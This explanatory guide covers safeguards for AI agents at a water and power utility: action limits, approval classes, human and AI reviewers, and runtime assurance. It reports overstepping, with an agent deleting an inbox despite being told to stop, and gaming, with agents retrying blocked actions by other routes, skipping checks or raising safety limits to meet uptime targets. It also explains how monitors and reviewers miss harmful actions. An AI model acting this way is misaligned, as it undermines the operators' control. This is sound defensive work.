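A monitor can share a weakness with the model it monitors. Anthropic replayed known incidents to test whether its newer monitors would have caught them. One type, which reviews the model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the malicious package incident because it also accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. Monitors that block actions in real time caught the behaviour reliably. These results are weaker evidence of how the monitors would handle new incidents.

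For the scheduler, an AI monitor that reads the agent's explanations is therefore a poor substitute for the gateway, which checks addresses against a list and ignores explanations. The gateway checks only the destination, so it cannot catch a foolish booking sent to an approved system. The capacity rule complements the gateway because it depends on the state of the pumps and can catch such a booking.

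A sandbox and network isolation would be less independent of each other if a contractor could change both through the same administrator account. To find such connections, a utility can check which protections would fail if something went wrong with each account, configuration file or shared service. If more than one would fail, it can split the accounts or have someone who did not build the system test each protection separately.

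## Action limits and human approval

The gateway around the water utility's scheduling agent lets through any correctly formed booking, and the permission checks confirm only that the agent may make bookings. The utility therefore also needs action limits, which are rules enforced outside the AI model on which actions an agent may take, how often and within what values. An example is the capacity rule that rejects a booking if it would take two pumps out of service at once.

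The utility could instead write "never book out both pumps at once" in the agent's instructions. The model would receive this sentence as text, along with work orders, emails and the manager's wish to reduce crew travel. Like any instruction in a prompt, it would make a double booking less likely but could not rule one out, because other text in the model's input can outweigh it. The same rule in the booking system, which carries out bookings, compares two numbers and gives the same result whatever the model has read.

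*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) cites the case of a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) calls instructions alone "a weak defense" and advises placing limits as close as possible to the effect they control. For the scheduler, this means putting limits in the booking system rather than in the agent's own software, so that they also cover other agents and any route around that software. Instructions are still useful because an agent given the rule will probably submit fewer bookings that the system has to reject.

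### What each kind of limit misses

An allow list names the permitted actions and blocks all others. Its usual weakness is an entry that permits more than it seems to. If a coding agent may run Python, for example, it can run any Python program, including one that deletes files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users of the company's coding agent had written their own allow rules for system commands by June 2026. Many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. The utility would make the same mistake if it allowed a tool called "update record" that can edit every field, including the one that marks an order as complete.

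A deny list names forbidden actions. It is quick to write, but it misses dangers that nobody thought of and other ways to reach the same result. For example, an agent that cannot delete a booking could move it to the year 2099 instead. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) combines a deny list with an allow list. The deny rules apply first, then the allow rules, and any action that neither covers goes to a person, so an unclassified new tool waits for a decision instead of running.

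Limits on values catch large errors but miss mistakes that fall within the allowed range. For example, a booking system that allows outages of one to 72 hours will reject an 800-hour outage from an agent that has dropped a decimal point, but it will accept an eight-hour outage on the wrong pump.

Rate limits cap the harm an agent can do by repeating an action. The scheduler makes about 40 bookings a month, so the utility could allow five changes a day. This limit would stop an agent from cancelling the whole calendar after five cancellations, but it would not prevent a single disastrous booking. The utility may need to make 30 changes the day after a storm, so the shift manager should be able to raise the limit for a day.

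Spending limits need a cumulative cap, because an agent with a $500 limit per order can split a $3,000 purchase into six orders. Even with a cap, spending limits don't control what the money is used for. In one of OpenAI's examples, an invoice agent finds that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount are permitted, but nobody has authorised the agent to commit the company to a contract.

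Some harm is visible only across several actions. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe an agent that is allowed to send an outside auditor only the totals of some invoices. A hidden instruction leads it to copy the raw invoice rows into a report, which it then asks to send. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, so the violation is visible only to someone who knows how the agent made the file.

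One research team built a monitor that gives each new file the combined history of the files used to create it. Before an agent sends anything, the monitor compares this history with the user's restriction and returns "allowed", "violation" or, if the records are incomplete, "unknown". In tests with two small language models, agents without the monitor carried out unauthorised actions in 52 and 58 of 120 attack runs. When the monitor blocked violations and unknown cases, the counts fell to 6 and 7, and each agent completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. With some records missing, the monitor detected 64% of the violations that built up over several steps, down from 86%, and agents completed only 77% of legitimate tasks. A utility whose older systems keep incomplete logs should expect results closer to those with missing records.

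A cruder sequence limit needs much less information. The gateway would only have to record whether the scheduler has opened staff records during a job. If it has, the gateway could block all the scheduler's email to outside addresses until the job ends, though this would stop some harmless messages.

When an agent is refused an action, it sometimes tries another way. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that repeated a software release command with an option to skip an automatic check after the release had failed that check. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, saw the agent continue by another approach and could not tell whether it still respected the boundary. Repeated refusals should therefore count as a warning. Claude Code stops the agent and brings in a person when a reviewing model rejects three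 of the agent's actions in a row, or 20 in a session.

### Sorting actions into three classes

ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, but they leave the operator to define the classes. A simple scheme has three: actions the agent can take automatically within its limits, actions a person must approve first, and actions the agent cannot take. The table applies this scheme to a utility that supplies water and electricity, with illustrative ratings.

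| Action | Impact of a bad error | Likelihood of error | Reversibility | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a pump's sensor history | Very low | Low | Nothing to undo | Automatic |
| Save a draft work order | Low | Medium | Staff can delete it in seconds | Automatic |
| Book a routine outage at a station with a spare pump, two days ahead | Medium | Medium | Staff can cancel until the crew starts | Automatic, within the capacity rule and a daily cap |
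| Order a spare part | Medium | Medium | Staff can usually cancel before dispatch | Automatic up to $500, with a weekly cap; approved above that |
| Text customers about an interruption | High: thousands may act on a false notice | Medium | A correction may come too late | Approved |
| Delete a log | High: evidence disappears | High, because requests are often vague | None without a separate copy | Approved |
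| Isolate a feeder (disconnect a line that supplies a district from a substation) | Very high: a hospital or home medical equipment may lose power | Medium | Power can return in minutes, but injuries may be permanent | Forbidden |
| Change its own permissions or limits | Very high: the other limits depend on them | Unknown | Staff can restore the settings, but not always undo what the agent did meanwhile | Forbidden |

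Likelihood should count least of the three factors, because testing cannot establish that a serious error is extremely rare. An estimate of likelihood can be a good reason to move an action into a stricter class, but not to relax its class. Isolating a feeder would stay forbidden even if the agent had chosen the correct feeder in 500 simulations.

The utility can sometimes make an action easier to reverse. For example, if the maintenance system keeps deleted work orders for 90 days, a wrong deletion does little harm, provided somebody notices within that time. Even automatic actions need a rate limit, because one draft is harmless but 5,000 could bury the urgent ones.

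The number of classes is a compromise. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* warns that having too few classes blocks safe actions, while having too many makes them a burden to maintain. Treating every change to a booking alike would send trivial changes to a planner. Sixty classes would handle each change better, but they would probably be out of date after the first reorganisation.

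### Who decides when to ask

ASD's ACSC and its co-authors say that system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs approval. This is because an error that leads an agent to a wrong action can also make that action look routine to it. If the scheduler has confused pump 1 with pump 2, it has no reason to ask about the booking. A hidden instruction can also tell the agent that the manager has already approved. In the UK simulations, GPT-6 Astra did ask for permission, but it sometimes treated an automated reply as approval.

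Conventional software should therefore look up the class of an action from the tool and the values in the request, and ignore how the agent describes the action. The agent may still ask for approval where the rules do not require it, since answering an unnecessary question takes only a few minutes.

People can also write rules that leave most decisions to be made later. Yan had 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's requests. One group set a rule in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four consequences, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. In this group, 148 of the unrequested actions went ahead, about 60%, and participants had personally approved 133 of them. People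 who judged every action individually blocked about 20 percentage points more of the unrequested actions.

Yan compared whole designs, so the experiment does not isolate why the rules did worse. Utility engineers would also know their systems better than these participants knew theirs. But a manager who is unsure about an action will be tempted to mark it as needing approval and leave the decision to the night shift. Forbidding actions that an agent never needs means reviewers don't have to handle requests for them.

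### The patching agent and the firewall logs

Log deletion is one action that should require human approval. In the agencies' scenario, a malicious insider asked the patching agent to clean up the firewall logs along with a routine patch. The agent deleted the logs because it had broad write access across the file system.

Firewall logs record connections into and out of a network, so they may hold the only evidence of what the insider did earlier. If they are deleted and there is no separate copy, nobody can restore them or find out what they contained. A filter for malicious wording could easily let the deletion request through, because it looks ordinary: staff do delete old logs to free disk space.

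ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend quarantining any request to delete logs or audit records until a person has reviewed and approved it. With that rule, the scenario could run like this:

1. The agent installs the patch. It has no write access to the logs, so it can only submit a deletion request to the log server.
2. The server holds the request and leaves the logs untouched.
3. A reviewer from outside the requester's team sees who asked, which logs and dates the request covers, and whether a copy exists.
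4. She finds that the patch does not require the deletion and that the organisation must keep these logs for another ten months. She refuses and reports the request. If the disk really is full, she has the logs moved to other storage.

An ambiguous instruction can cause trouble even when no one intends harm. Anthropic describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a program's code). The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, but the user may have meant only the copies on his own machine.

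A conventional program can routinely delete logs once their retention period ends. An agent would then rarely have a good reason to request a deletion, so the reviewer would receive few requests and have grounds to examine each one closely.

### What a reviewer needs to see

Approval prompts often show a command but not what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of trouble with agents and files and found uninformative prompts in 31. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

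Hossain and colleagues propose showing the user's original restriction, the exact action, its combined effect with earlier steps, and the evidence for that effect. *Let the Agent Do It?* adds that prompts could show whether the user can recover from the action. For a pump booking, the planner's screen might contain:

- Original instruction: "Repair pump 2 this week. Keep the station running."
- Exact action: book pump 2 out on Thursday from 8 am to 4 pm.
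- Combined effect: pump 1 is still in pieces, so the station would have no working pump.
- Evidence: pump 1's job record and its live status, each with a time stamp, and a note of any missing data.
- Way back: cancel by telephone before the crew starts work.

The software should take these facts from the utility's records. If the agent wrote the summary, it would probably repeat any mistake that led to the request. The approval should cover only the action shown on the screen, so changing the pump or the time requires a new approval. A request that nobody answers in time should be treated as refused.

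Hossain and colleagues tested how much the display matters. They divided 80 volunteers among four interfaces and gave each person 12 requests, half of which violated the user's restrictions.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
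| Those details, the user's restriction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The further gain from organising those facts is uncertain, because the 95% interval runs from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 whether or not the facts were organised. Even with the best interface, they approved almost one in four unsafe requests.

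### Reviewing 400 actions a day

Human approval can quickly use up staff time. In a hypothetical example, an agent proposes 400 actions a day, and a proper review of each takes six minutes, including a check of the live pump status. Reviewing every action would take 40 hours a day, or five people working eight hours without a break. Reviewing only the 5% with high impact would mean 20 reviews, which would take one person two hours.

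Suppose that 1% of those 20 daily requests are harmful, or 73 a year, and that reviewers miss one in five of them. Reviewers would then approve about 15 harmful actions a year (20 × 0.01 × 0.2 × 365 = 14.6). At the miss rates that Hossain and colleagues measured, they would approve about 18 a year with the best interface and 40 with the bare description.

Sending 15 false text messages a year would be embarrassing, but wrongly isolating 15 feeders could kill someone, so the agent may not isolate feeders at all under the table. For the actions that remain, a fixed rule that rejects half the harmful requests beforehand would reduce the 15 a year to about seven, and it works equally well at any hour.

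Nobody reviews the other 380 daily actions. If 0.1% of them are harmful, that adds 139 harmful actions a year, which the utility can tolerate only if it was right to class them as low-impact. Checking a random sample of eight a day would add 48 minutes to daily review time and could reveal actions that belong in a stricter class.

### Approval fatigue and automation bias

In this example, the reviewer should approve 99 out of 100 requests and sees a harmful one about once every five days. Such work encourages approval fatigue (a loss of attention after many similar requests) and automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it). Psychologists described both problems long before LLM agents existed. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2010 field experiment by Böhme and Köpsell, in which people accepted consent dialogs without much thought when the dialogs resembled familiar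 boilerplate. They also cite a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found automation bias in experts as well as novices.

Anthropic measured the effect with agents before it made review by a second AI model the default in Claude Code. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. If the utility's reviewers refused harmful requests at the same overall rate as the testers, they would approve about 63 of the 73 a year.

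The company had a commercial interest in this result, and the testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects. An operator who knows the district would probably check a request to cut its water more carefully. The study still gives good reason to doubt that frequent prompts keep people alert.

Anthropic also reports that its users approve 97% of permission prompts. This is weaker evidence, since most commands are harmless and even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which is more revealing. Plans may be easier to disagree with, but people may also engage more with one larger decision that they understand. The utility could therefore have a planner approve the week's schedule as a whole, and software would then reject any booking that departs from it.

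Fatigue can also lead people to remove the check. In 80 of the 290 file reports, users had switched on automatic approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* cautions that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. A long record of approvals is therefore a poor reason to make an action automatic. Planted errors, like those in the scheduler's trial, provide better evidence.

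Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users let the agent work longer without step-by-step approval but interrupt it more often. This kind of supervision can work for a draft schedule, which takes effect days later, but not for a breaker, which opens in a fraction of a second, before anyone can interrupt.

### A second agent as reviewer

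To reduce the load on people, ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend using a second agent to check new tasks against policy, and having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes. For example, if the scheduler makes a harmful booking 1% of the time, and the checking agent independently fails 1% of the time, both fail in 0.01% of cases (0.01 × 0.01).

However, if half of each agent's failures have a common cause, the two agents have the same problem as sandbox layers with a shared weakness. Both fail together in about 0.5% of cases (0.005 + 0.005 × 0.005), so the second agent only halves the number of harmful bookings.

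At the utility, both agents could fail from a common cause. For example, they might read the same outdated pump status or follow the same instruction hidden in an email. Using a different model for the checker may remove some shared blind spots, but both agents would still read the outdated status.

Anthropic reduces the overlap by giving its reviewing model the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages the agent has read. The agent's explanations therefore cannot sway the reviewer towards a bad decision, and a hidden instruction on a web page does not reach the reviewer directly. However, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent found a job number in a real record or made it up.

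In the company's tests, this reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that staff examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly assessed whether the user had agreed to the action. The insider's request would be similarly difficult, because a user did ask for the logs to be cleaned up.

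The 17% was measured on mistakes that agents actually made, so it already reflects any causes of error the agent and reviewer shared. That makes it more useful than a general error rate. If an agent goes wrong in 1% of its actions and the reviewer approves 17% of those, 0.17% of all actions would be both harmful and approved. That is 17 times the rate expected if the agent and reviewer each failed 1% of the time, independently. The sample is small and comes from coding, so a utility would have to measure its own reviewer on its own agent's mistakes.

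Letting an agent retry after a block can weaken the check further. Cursor, which makes a coding agent, reports that its reviewing model blocks about 4% of the actions it examines and sends an explanation back to the agent, which can often find a safer approach. Only about 7% of chats lead to an interruption for the user. But if a reviewer misses 17% of harmful requests and an agent makes three independent attempts, the chance that at least one passes is 43% (1 − 0.83³). Real attempts are unlikely to be fully independent, but the utility should still limit the number of retries.

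In the study with 1,053 testers, the AI reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than people did. It stopped 800 commands that a person had approved, while people stopped six that it had allowed. These counts imply that both missed 110 commands, or 10.4%, compared with the 9.5% expected if their failures had been independent. Adding the human decisions to the AI reviewer's would have raised the share of blocked commands only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

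These findings do not show that the utility can do without human reviewers. The testers were clicking through routine prompts, whereas the utility's reviewer handles 20 requests a day, with six minutes and a clear statement of the effect for each. Neither Anthropic nor Hossain and colleagues tested that arrangement. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. OpenAI advises against relying only on advisory checks, such as a reviewing model, to prevent effects that must never happen automatically.

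The utility could have a second agent screen the 380 low-impact actions and keep its human reviewer for the other 20. At Anthropic's false-alarm rate of 0.4%, the second agent would wrongly refuse one or two actions a day. The capacity rule would still apply to every booking, including those a person has approved.

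## Keeping physical processes within safe limits

When the water utility's scheduling agent makes a bad booking, a planner or crew usually has hours or days to cancel it. The utility may also want an agent to help run the plant, for example by filling a storage tank at night, when electricity for the pumps is cheap. But a wrong command to the tank's inlet valve takes effect within seconds.

For such cases, the May 2026 guidance refers operators to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (December 2025), which CISA and ASD's ACSC wrote with seven other agencies. The principles cover language models and agents as well as other machine learning. Like the May guidance, they are voluntary and include no measurements of how well they work. The agencies advise operators to consider established technology first. A timer and a table of electricity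 prices might be enough for filling a tank at night.

### Where predictive models and language models belong

The Purdue model divides an industrial organisation's equipment and networks into levels, from the devices that touch the physical process up to the business network. The agencies use it to list established and potential uses of AI:

| Level | Example at the water utility | Uses of AI that the agencies list |
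|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | The tank's level sensor and inlet valve | A source of data for training predictive models |
| 1: local controllers | The programmable controller that moves the valve | Small predictive models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a safe state |
| 2: local supervisory systems | The control-room screens for one site | Predictive models that detect early signs of faults and alert operators |
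| 3: site-wide supervisory systems | The database of past readings | Predictive maintenance and recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Email, billing and maintenance planning | Agents and language models that improve workflows, and analysis of plant data |

A predictive model is a machine-learning model with one narrow task, such as estimating from vibration readings when a bearing will fail. CISA and ASD's ACSC place these models mainly at levels 0 to 3, and language models at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. This placement describes typical use and does not forbid an agent at a lower level. But the agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, both for safety and because AI may respond too slowly.

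Their firmest judgement is that AI such as LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. By safety they mean physical safety, such as preventing injury and damage to property. They warn that AI may be too unreliable to make critical decisions by itself, and that it can hallucinate, or produce a plausible but false answer.

Choosing how full the tank may get is a safety decision, unlike choosing the cheapest hours to fill it. An agent with permission to set any target level could set one at the brim to save electricity. The utility therefore has to fix the highest permitted level in equipment that the agent cannot change.

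### How data leaves the plant and advice returns

An agent on the business network needs plant data, but a connection that lets it fetch the data could also let an attacker into the plant. CISA and ASD's ACSC prefer a push-based design, in which a system inside the plant sends data out and the AI system has no standing access to the plant. Where data must cross into the business network, they recommend one-way transfer and an audited staging area.

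The strictest version uses a data diode, hardware that can carry signals in only one direction, such as an optical fibre with a transmitter at the plant end and only a receiver at the other. An attacker with a stolen password cannot reverse it. The plant also gets no confirmation that a file has arrived, so the utility should number the files to let the receiving side detect missing ones. A firewall that permits only outgoing connections is cheaper, but replies still travel back into the plant.

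Suppose the agent calculates that the utility could save money by filling the tank to 6.9 metres at night instead of 6.5. Its recommendation could reach the plant like this:

1. The sensor reports the tank's level to the local controller, and a database at level 3 stores the readings.
2. Every 15 minutes, a program in the plant network pushes a copy through the diode to a staging server, which checks the format and logs the transfer.
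3. The agent reads the copy on the business network. It writes a recommendation that includes the new level, the expected saving and the readings behind it.
4. An engineer compares the recommendation with the tank's drawings, its alarm settings and the gauge on site.
5. She submits a change request under the utility's normal procedure for plant settings. A colleague reviews it, and they test the new value on a spare controller and record the old one.
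6. An authorised engineer enters 6.9 metres at a workstation inside the plant network and watches the first night's filling.

The agencies likewise recommend putting AI advice through existing change management. This may take days, which is acceptable for a night-time target but not for an emergency. The process also depends on the engineer in step 4. If the recommendation is based on a faulty sensor reading and she checks only the agent's arithmetic, she will probably approve it, so she needs the on-site gauge as separate evidence.

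Equipment with built-in AI can bypass this arrangement. CISA and ASD's ACSC note that some OT devices now include AI that may need an internet connection. If a new pump controller exchanges data with its vendor's cloud service, the plant has an unplanned two-way connection. The agencies advise operators to ask whether a product can work without continuous access to the vendor's cloud, to require details of its AI features in the contract, and to keep control over switching those features off.

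### Safety instrumented systems

Some errors will get through any change procedure, and valves and controllers can also fail for reasons unrelated to the agent. Plants with serious hazards therefore often have a safety instrumented system, which brings the process to a safe state when a measurement reaches a dangerous level. This system works independently of the normal controls, with its own sensors, logic and actuators.

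At a pumping station, a safety system might consist of a pressure sensor on the water main, a small safety controller and a switch that cuts power to the pump. If the pressure exceeds 10 bar, the safety controller opens the switch, whatever command the normal controller is sending.

This protection, like the layers around a sandbox, depends on the two systems failing independently. If an agent can command the pump and raise the pressure limit, one error or hidden instruction can defeat both systems.

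An agent with an uptime target would also score better if it raised the limit, because each automatic shutdown counts as downtime. The utility might not notice the change for years, because the safety system rarely has to act.

The agent therefore must not be able to change the safety system's limits or program, alter its sensor readings, or use the bypasses that technicians need during maintenance. The agent can safely receive a one-way copy of the system's status. The utility also has to consider indirect access, because a coding agent on an engineer's laptop could alter the safety program if the engineer later connects that laptop to the safety controller.

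### Runtime assurance

A safety instrumented system often shuts equipment down, which is an expensive way to correct an agent that makes frequent mistakes. Runtime assurance can intervene earlier and keep the process running. In the Simplex architecture, a widely used form of runtime assurance, an untrusted controller runs the process, and a simple monitor switches control to a trusted backup controller if the process gets too close to a dangerous state. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of an aircraft ground-collision avoidance system whose backup controller performs a predefined roll-and-pull manoeuvre.

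The main design question is when the monitor should hand control to the trusted controller. *Certified Control* (2021) distinguishes the safe region, which contains all acceptable states, from a smaller recovery region inside it, where the trusted controller can always keep the process safe. The monitor hands over at the boundary of the recovery region, because waiting until the edge of the safe region would be too late. For example, a car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour two metres from a wall is still in the safe region because it has not crashed, but its brakes can no longer prevent a crash.

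Engineers have to verify the monitor and the backup controller, which can both be simple, but they do not have to verify the agent. *S3A* (2012) notes that the design also allows safe upgrades to the untrusted controller. This is useful with language models, because a vendor can replace the model without invalidating the safety calculation.

### A worked example: filling a tank

Suppose the tank has a floor area of 50 square metres and its level must not exceed 8 metres. The supply can deliver at most 0.5 cubic metres of water a second, so the level rises by at most 0.5 ÷ 50 = 0.01 metres a second. The agent controls the inlet valve. A monitor checks the level every 10 seconds, and the trusted controller takes 60 seconds to close the valve.

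In the worst case, the water passes the handover level just after a check, so the monitor reacts 10 seconds later. The calculation cautiously assumes that water enters at the full rate until the valve is completely shut, and that customers draw none of it. The level then rises for 70 seconds:

0.01 × (10 + 60) = 0.7 metres

The handover must therefore come at 8 − 0.7 = 7.3 metres. The general formula is:

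handover level = limit − (maximum inflow ÷ floor area) × (time between checks + closing time)

This formula does not include the agent's reliability. Even if the agent misreads the level or follows an attacker's instruction to flood the site, the water stops at or below 8 metres. The utility doesn't need thousands of clean test runs to establish this. However, it gives up the use of the top 0.7 metres of the tank, which would hold 35 cubic metres, or about 9% of the tank's 400 cubic metre capacity.

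The utility can recover some of this storage. Checking every second would raise the handover by 0.09 metres and recover 4.5 cubic metres. A valve that closes in 30 seconds would recover 15 cubic metres, but closing it faster increases the pressure surge in the pipe. If engineers lock out one of two supply pumps for the winter and this halves the maximum inflow, the handover can be raised to 7.65 metres. They must then ensure that the agent cannot unlock the pump.

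*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) applies a more general version of this idea to mobile robots. The system calculates the safe region for the current context while the robot is running, which gives the untrusted controller more freedom. The design remained safe in tests where the team introduced faults.

The utility also has to decide when the agent gets control back. If the agent regained control at 7.29 metres, it could start filling again at once, and the valve might open and close all night. The monitor could instead return control only after the level falls below 6.8 metres, and require an operator's decision after three handovers in a day.

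### What the tank calculation assumes

The calculation holds only under certain conditions:

| Assumption | Result if it is false | Possible precaution |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor shows the true level | If it reads 0.3 metres too low, the water can reach 8.3 metres | A second sensor of a different type, with an alarm if the two disagree |
| The valve closes within 60 seconds | If it takes 90 seconds, the water can reach 8.3 metres; if it jams, the tank can overflow | Regular closing tests and a second valve |
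| Inflow never exceeds 0.5 cubic metres a second | At 0.7, the water can reach 8.28 metres | A measurement at full pump output, repeated after any change to pumps or pipes |
| The monitor and trusted controller keep running | If either crashes, there may be no handover | Separate hardware, and a valve that closes if it loses their signal |

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) emphasises that the guarantee requires the monitor and the safety controller to work correctly in every control cycle. If they share an operating system with the untrusted controller, a crash in that system can break the guarantee. *S3A* describes a design that puts the monitor and the safety controller on a separate processor. Someone could still tamper with a trusted controller, as happened when the Stuxnet malware reprogrammed an industrial controller.

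An agent can also make these assumptions less reliable without raising the level above 7.3 metres. If it opens and closes the valve every minute, the valve may wear out and fail to close when the monitor needs it. The utility can prevent this by limiting valve movements per hour. It also needs a lower limit on the tank level, because nothing in the calculation prevents the agent from leaving the tank empty.

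The sensor assumption matters especially when the monitor and the agent use the same data. Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, studied this problem in a simulated power network with many solar installations. Each request was to release more solar power, which raises the local voltage. A checking program, or gate, calculated the resulting voltage and rejected any request that would push it over the limit.

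With correct data, the gate approved 3% of unsafe requests. When Xia simulated an attacker who falsified the data from the solar installations in a way that standard tests for bad measurements did not detect, the gate approved 95%. Another gate, which also used independent readings from electricity meters and could try part of the change first, approved only 3.1%, although attacks designed specifically against it raised this to 20%.

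The independent gate also rejected 22% of safe requests. Xia chose requests close to the voltage limit, so the rate should be lower in ordinary work. Making the original gate stricter was worse. With a 1% safety margin, it rejected every safe request and still approved 22% of unsafe ones under attack.

A gate can also fail without an attacker if its model of the network is wrong. *TwinGridShield* (2026) proposes a similar gate for language-model agents, and Xia reports that that gate's unsafe approvals rose to 30% when its model overstated power line capacity by 20%. At the tank, the monitor should have its own level sensor on its own cable, and engineers should measure the inflow instead of relying on old drawings.

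### When stopping is not safe

Closing the inlet valve is a safe response to a full tank, but only for a while. If the district uses 0.1 cubic metres a second, a tank filled to 7.3 metres will be empty in about an hour. The trusted controller must therefore also reopen the valve when the level gets low.

Other processes can become dangerous much sooner if they stop:

| Process | Why stopping can cause harm | What the trusted controller might do |
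|---|---|---|
| Cooling a chemical reactor | The reaction may continue to produce heat | Keep the cooling on and reduce the flow of reactants |
| Ventilating a road tunnel or hospital | Fumes or germs can build up | Run the fans at a fixed, tested speed |
| Balancing a power grid | Supply must match demand continuously, so disconnecting a large generator can trigger further outages | Return to conventional frequency control and the operators' last schedule |

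For each process, engineers have to identify a safe state and confirm that the backup controller can reach it from any state the agent might leave the process in. CISA and ASD's ACSC note that each infrastructure sector has its own safety states and procedures. They recommend failsafe mechanisms that return any AI-enabled process to traditional automation or manual operation, with thresholds that determine when this happens.

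Staff can run a process manually only if they still know how. The agencies warn that heavy reliance on AI can erode these skills. If an agent handles all routine operation, operators get less practice and are left with only the difficult cases. The agencies recommend training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature or voltage readings and their own senses.

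The utility could have each shift fill the tank by hand once a month, sometimes with the level display switched off so that staff have to use the gauge on site. This would take a few hours of staff time and reduce the savings on electricity. Practice is even more important where there is less time to react. An operator with an hour before the tank runs dry can look up the procedure, but one balancing a grid may have only seconds.

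### Trials of agents in industrial control

Researchers have begun to test language-model agents on industrial tasks, mostly in simulation. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) used a physical rig with two small heaters, and a simulation of it, to compare language models with PID control, a standard feedback method that needs no AI. *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) simulated a mixing plant and a chemical reactor, introduced faults and had agents propose ways to recover. Xia also had three Claude models decide on requests in the simulated power network.

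| Trial | Setting | Success | Unsafe or rejected actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vyas and Mercangöz | **Physical** heaters, GPT-3.5 | Average temperature error about 35% larger than with PID control | The check on power limits triggered 20 retries |
| Vyas and colleagues | **Simulated** mixing plant | GPT-4.1-mini: 60 of 60 runs; GPT-4o-mini: 51 of 60 | With a degraded pump, 71 of GPT-4o-mini's 184 activations were wrong |
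| Vyas and colleagues | **Simulated** reactor | GPT-4.1-mini: 28 of 30 runs; GPT-4o-mini: 23 of 30 | No separate count of unsafe proposals |
| Xia | **Simulated** power network, three Claude models, no enforced gate | The models released 68–76% of the power requested in safe cases with correct data | Under false data, 0 of 174 unsafe requests led to a violation; with an added note that checks were unnecessary, 3 of 87 did |

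The mixing plant results look slightly better than they should, because the five faults account for only 50 of the 60 runs and the other ten apparently had no fault. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 41 of the 50 runs with faults. It never omitted a device it needed, but it sometimes switched on unnecessary ones, such as the degraded pump. An allow list of devices for each situation would block these errors.

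In the reactor, GPT-4o-mini did worst when the cooling valve was stuck nearly closed, recovering in only four of ten runs. When an agent found no acceptable solution within the retry limit, a fixed fallback policy took over. Vyas and colleagues counted these runs as failures because they were measuring the agents, even though the plant could have kept running.

Both models were small and dated by 2026, so newer models may do better. However, a separate monitoring system told the agents which fault had occurred, an advantage that real operators often lack. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI agents in the physical world, reports that some agents reliably approve valid actions when given complete evidence but succeed far less often when they have to gather the evidence and act themselves.

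The model was also too slow. On the physical heaters, a decision took 34 seconds on average and up to 73 seconds. The tank's level could rise 0.73 metres in that time, which is more than the safety margin, so the model could not monitor the tank. The heaters also kept changing temperature while the model revised its answers, which led to more retries. In the simulation, Vyas and Mercangöz could pause the process for 30 seconds while the model worked, but a real plant keeps running.

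The models also made basic errors in physics. One model gave both heaters equal power although one heater was already hotter. Vyas and Mercangöz suggest using such agents as advisers in non-critical roles before giving them direct control.

Researchers have also tested language models as advisers. On a physical testbed that reproduces the heat and fluid flows of a small nuclear reactor, a model read live data and advised the operator on starting power generation. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) reports that the model quoted readings correctly and recommended small steps with pauses between them. The test covered a single start-up scenario, so it provides no failure rate. *Large Language Models for Water Distribution Systems Modeling and Decision-Making* (Goldshtein, Perelman and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that turns questions about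 water networks into runs of a standard simulator. The engineer who reviews the new tank level could use such a tool without connecting it to the plant.

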